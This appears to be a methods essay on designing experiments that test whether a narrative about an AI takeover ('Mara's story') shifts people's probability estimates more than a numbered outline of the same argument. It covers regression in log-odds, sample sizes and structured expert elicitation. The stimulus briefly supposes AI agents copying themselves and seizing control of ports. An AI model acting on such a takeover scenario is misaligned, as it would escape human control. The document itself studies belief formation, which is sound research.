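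The strength of the reasons had the most effect on readers who were deeply absorbed in an intact story. We would expect the opposite if absorption hides weak arguments. However, the reasons came up in conversations that had little to do with the plot, so readers of Mara's story might still miss a gap in the argument because they are following the plot. Schreiner and colleagues also measured absorption instead of assigning it, so the readers who became absorbed may already have been more attentive.

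Effects that depend on a combination of two factors are also hard to replicate. In experiments published in 2008, Weisberg and colleagues found that irrelevant brain science made bad explanations more satisfying to non-experts. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues repeated the test with 430 people in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect* (2024). They found that brain science still raised the ratings of less expert readers, but found no evidence that its effect depended on whether the explanation was good or bad. Ratings also varied about as much between the 18 topics as between good and bad explanations. The results of an experiment with only Mara's story might therefore depend more on the details of that story than on the effect of stories in general, so researchers should write several pairs of stories and outlines.

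A more basic problem with the broken versions is that readers who already believe an agent could copy itself will supply the missing premise themselves, so they have no reason to lower their credence. The researchers should therefore remove a premise that few people take for granted, and ask everyone afterwards how well the text supported its conclusion.

That rating may be more informative than the credence. In the AI Impacts polls, real arguments raised the average estimate by only 0.07 in log-odds. If an intact argument moves people so little, removing a premise can hardly make a bigger difference. Detecting a change of 0.07 would take about 4,600 people per group, even with the most efficient analysis below.

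### Asking before and after

Asking for a credence before reading gives each person a baseline, but it may also affect their later answer, since people like to be consistent. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* describes an experiment in which agreeing with an argument affected people's ratings of its quality about three times as much as its actual quality did. The researchers suspected that stating an opinion first might have contributed to this effect, so in a second experiment half the participants rated the arguments before stating their opinions.

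Schreiner and colleagues dealt with the same risk by asking participants about their attitudes at least a week before the reading, among 20 questions on unrelated topics. A survey on AI could place its question about AI takeover among forecasts about pandemics and elections. It could also leave out the early question for a random fifth of participants, to test whether asking it changes later answers.

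After the reading, all participants should give an overall credence and then a probability for each premise. Rating each premise during the reading might reduce the influence of familiarity, but it would also interrupt the story and make it more like the outline. Cullen and Sharma, in *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study*, encouraged careful reading by telling participants that a comprehension quiz would affect their pay. The researchers should do this too, but keep people who fail in the main analysis. If the outline bores more people than the story does, excluding those who fail would leave an unusually keen outline group.

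Questions about ease have to come after the forecast, because people who notice the feeling may correct for it. To measure absorption in a story, Schreiner and colleagues used a six-question version of Green and Brock's scale, which is short enough to add to a survey.

The delayed question shows whether the gap lasts. If the story raised credences because it felt easy or familiar, the gap should shrink over a few weeks, as the effect of repetition does. But the gap could also grow, because outline readers might forget the premises sooner than story readers forget Mara. Asking people to write down the reasons they remember would help show whether a change in the gap came from the feeling of ease or familiarity fading or from people forgetting what they read.

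### The model in log-odds

The researchers can estimate all three effects with one regression:

$$\ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}=\beta_0+\beta_1S+\beta_2B+\beta_3(S\times B)+\beta_4\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}+\varepsilon$$

Here $p_0$ is a person's credence before reading and $p_1$ is their credence afterwards. $S$ is 1 for the story and 0 for the outline, and $B$ is 1 for the broken argument and 0 for the intact one. The last term, $\varepsilon$, covers everything else that makes people's answers differ. If each person answers about several stories or outlines, the model also needs terms for the person and for the text.

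With this coding, $\beta_1$ is the pull of the story when the argument is intact, and $\beta_2$ is the effect of removing the premise on outline readers. The interaction, $\beta_3$, is how much that effect differs among story readers. Suppose the four groups started out alike and gave these averages:

| Format | Intact argument | Missing premise | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 10% | 5% | −0.75 |
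| Story | 15% | 13% | −0.17 |

Then $\beta_1$ is 0.46, $\beta_2$ is −0.75, and $\beta_3$ is −0.17 − (−0.75), or 0.58. The missing premise halves the outline group's estimate but barely changes the story group's. A positive interaction like this would be evidence that the story makes the omission harder to notice.

These percentages are averages of log-odds converted back into probabilities, which usually differ from ordinary averages of the percentages. The choice of average matters most for people who give very low answers. The log-odds of 0% are undefined, so the researchers have to replace any zero with a small number. Using 0.01% instead of 0.1% lowers that person's log-odds by 2.3, five times the story effect in this example. The researchers should choose the number before they see the data and check whether a different one changes the result.

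They should also let people type any number instead of choosing a range. Kestin and Soares used ranges at Harvard, and the median probability rose from 50% to 70%, though the mean rose by only about 6 points.

The ratings of ease, familiarity and absorption don't belong in this regression. The story may have changed them, so holding them constant could remove part of the effect the researchers want to measure. A separate analysis can test whether people who found the text easier also gave higher credences, but it will only show a correlation.

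### A worked example

Suppose a participant gives the four premises of the takeover argument probabilities of 0.8, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, each assuming that the earlier ones are true. The probability of a takeover by this route is

$$0.8\times0.5\times0.4\times0.25=0.04,$$

or 4%. The participant also gives a 3% chance to a second route, a gradual loss of human control. If the two routes are independent, the total is

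$$1-(1-0.04)(1-0.03)\approx6.9\%.$$

Treating the two routes as independent is a simplification, but it makes little difference here because the total must be between 4% and 7% however they are related.

Now suppose that the average credence is 10% among people who read the intact outline and 15% among those who read the intact story. The gap is

$$\ln\frac{0.15}{0.85}-\ln\frac{0.10}{0.90}\approx0.46.$$

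The number of people needed to detect it depends on how much their answers vary. A standard deviation of 2 in log-odds would mean that, in a group centred on 10%, about two-thirds of the answers fall between 1.5% and 45%. That is a wide spread, but people do disagree this much about AI. Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007), in *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, give a formula for the number of people in each group:

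$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}\,(1-r^2)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, $\Delta$ is the gap, and $r$ is the correlation between people's earlier and later answers. The numbers in brackets, as in the calculation for Field's survey, give an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the researchers ignore the earlier answers, they need about 294 people per group. If they use them in the regression and $r$ is 0.8, they need about 106. (Borm and colleagues advise adding one person per group, which matters only in very small studies.)

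The rule of thumb in Lehr's *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared* (1992) gives a similar figure of 299 without the earlier answers. Ashkinaze and colleagues planned for 300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, the size of the gap in this example.

Asking beforehand reduces the required sample more when people's earlier and later answers are more strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, the experiment needs about 220 people per group. The formula also assumes that the relation between earlier and later answers is the same in both groups. It won't be if, for example, the story mainly affects people who started with very low credences, and the experiment might then need more people.

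Testing whether stories hide gaps takes more people. To detect an interaction of 0.46, the researchers would need about 588 people in each of the four groups, or about 2,350 in total. If they adjusted for each person's earlier answers, and those correlated at 0.8 with the later ones, they would need about 212 per group, or 850 in total.

A gap of 0.46 may also be optimistic. Rahmani and colleagues found 14 comparisons between stories and plain messages, and the average difference in beliefs was almost zero. Finding no difference would still be useful. With 106 people per group and the same correlation, an estimated gap of zero would have a 95% interval from about -0.32 to 0.32. If outline readers averaged 10%, that interval would rule out an average much above 13% for story readers.

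### What the comparison can't show

The outline group's answer isn't the true probability, or even necessarily the more reasonable answer. In the example, outline readers averaged 10%, while the participant's premises implied 6.9%. If that participant was typical, the outline readers may have considered routes that the text left out or multiplied the probabilities incorrectly.

An outline can also have an effect of its own. Cullen and Sharma gave Americans an argument for a wall on the Mexican border, either as prose or as a map that showed with colour, lines and shapes how the claims supported one another. Among prose readers, opponents of the wall thought the argument much less intelligent than supporters did, but map readers showed no such clear difference. A jumbled map, with the claims arranged illogically, gave much the same results as the prose, so the visible structure seems to have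 mattered, not just the look of a diagram. Opponents' support for the wall also rose slightly more after the map than after the prose. The study was a small pilot, but it suggests that a clear outline might persuade some people more than a story. A fifth group that reads about something unrelated would show which format had moved people's credences.

For the comparison to work, the versions must also make the same claims, and the people who wrote them are poorly placed to judge whether they do. Raters who don't know the purpose of the study should list every claim in one version, and other raters should check whether each claim is in its counterpart. Mara's story would probably fail this test. It has agents running the ports by autumn, which implies that a takeover could happen within months, but the numbered premises don't mention speed. The researchers would have to add this claim to the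 outline or remove the date from the story.

Language models could help test early drafts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes panels of language models that take on expert roles, give estimates, receive feedback and revise. Because every input is explicit, a researcher can run the same panel again after changing only the text. If the models extract different claims from the two versions, the researcher can rewrite the texts before paying human participants. The models' probabilities wouldn't show how people will react.

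Random assignment spreads people's past exposure roughly evenly between the groups but can't remove it. If decades of films had doubled the odds everyone gives to an AI takeover, both groups would start 0.69 too high in log-odds, and the gap between them might be the same as if the films had never existed.

Researchers can at least measure the effect of a little more familiarity. A few days before the main survey, half of the participants could sort many statements by topic, including the premises, as in experiments on repetition. Everyone would read the outline, and $S$ in the regression would indicate whether a participant had seen the premises in the sorting task. The effect is likely to be small because few people are new to these ideas.

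### A version for ten experts

Ten experts are too few for a randomised comparison. With five in each group and no earlier answers to compare against, the smallest difference the study would have an 80% chance of detecting is about 3.5 in log-odds, equivalent to the difference between probabilities of 10% and 79%. All ten experts should therefore go through the same steps, and the researchers should compare each expert's answers over time.

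The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") is a good basis for this procedure. In *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 experts, who make private estimates, discuss them and then make new private estimates. For a probability, each expert gives the lowest plausible figure, then the highest, and then a best guess. This order makes experts consider extreme possibilities before they settle on a number.

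Hemming and colleagues advise holding back background material until after the first estimates, because experts may anchor on it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the same protocol but shows experts the full risk model and background at the start. Showing the material first makes sense when experts are estimating the parts of an agreed model. Here the researchers want to know how the material changes experts' estimates, so they need an estimate from before the experts see it.

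Next, each expert privately writes down the premises of the best argument that an AI takeover will happen, other ways one could happen, and the best reasons to expect that it won't. A facilitator combines these into one outline. The experts then give probabilities for the premises and the other routes, and a new overall probability of a takeover.

With four premises and one other route, this is six questions, but the number can grow quickly. One model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) covered ransomware attacks on smaller companies. It had ten risk factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert would have had to provide 50 estimates, with ranges and written reasons. To reduce the number, the researchers didn't ask about factors already at least 85% likely.

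The facilitator returns everyone's answers under code names, along with the overall probability that each expert's own premises imply. An expert whose premises imply 6.9% but who gives an overall credence of 20% has a gap to explain. The outline may omit an important route, or one of the premises may deserve a higher probability. The experts discuss such gaps without having to agree, then make their second private estimates.

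If the premises depend on each other in complicated ways, the panel can use a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020) presents software that lets groups without special training build one, again with members working privately first. Its training example is a swimmer accused of doping. The probability that she cheated is 32% after one positive test and 96% after a second, but falls to 49% when her doctor confirms that she took a permitted medicine that can trigger the test. People find this kind of updating difficult. The software does it without error, but it can't correct an expert who gives a link too high a probability because a film made that link seem natural.

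When the researchers combine the answers, one extreme answer can dominate the average of a small group. Hemming and colleagues describe a case in which experts estimated the density of starfish on a reef. All but one put it at 0.5 or lower, but the remaining answer raised the average to 10.16. After discussion the average fell to 0.32, and the true figure was 0.14. If nine experts put the risk of takeover at 2% and the tenth at 90%, the average is about 11% and the median is 2%. The researchers should publish all ten answers beside any summary.

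In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (2018), Hemming, Walshe and colleagues found that pooled estimates almost always beat those of individual experts on questions with checkable answers. Pooling works by cancelling errors that differ between people, so it won't help much if the experts all share a mistaken impression of how an AI takeover would go.

Last, after giving their second estimates, the experts read Mara's story and may revise their credence once more. Anyone who does so has to name the claim in the story that changed their mind. If the outline lacks that claim, the facilitator adds it and the panel estimates its probability. If an expert can't name one, the researchers report that expert's credence from both before and after the story.
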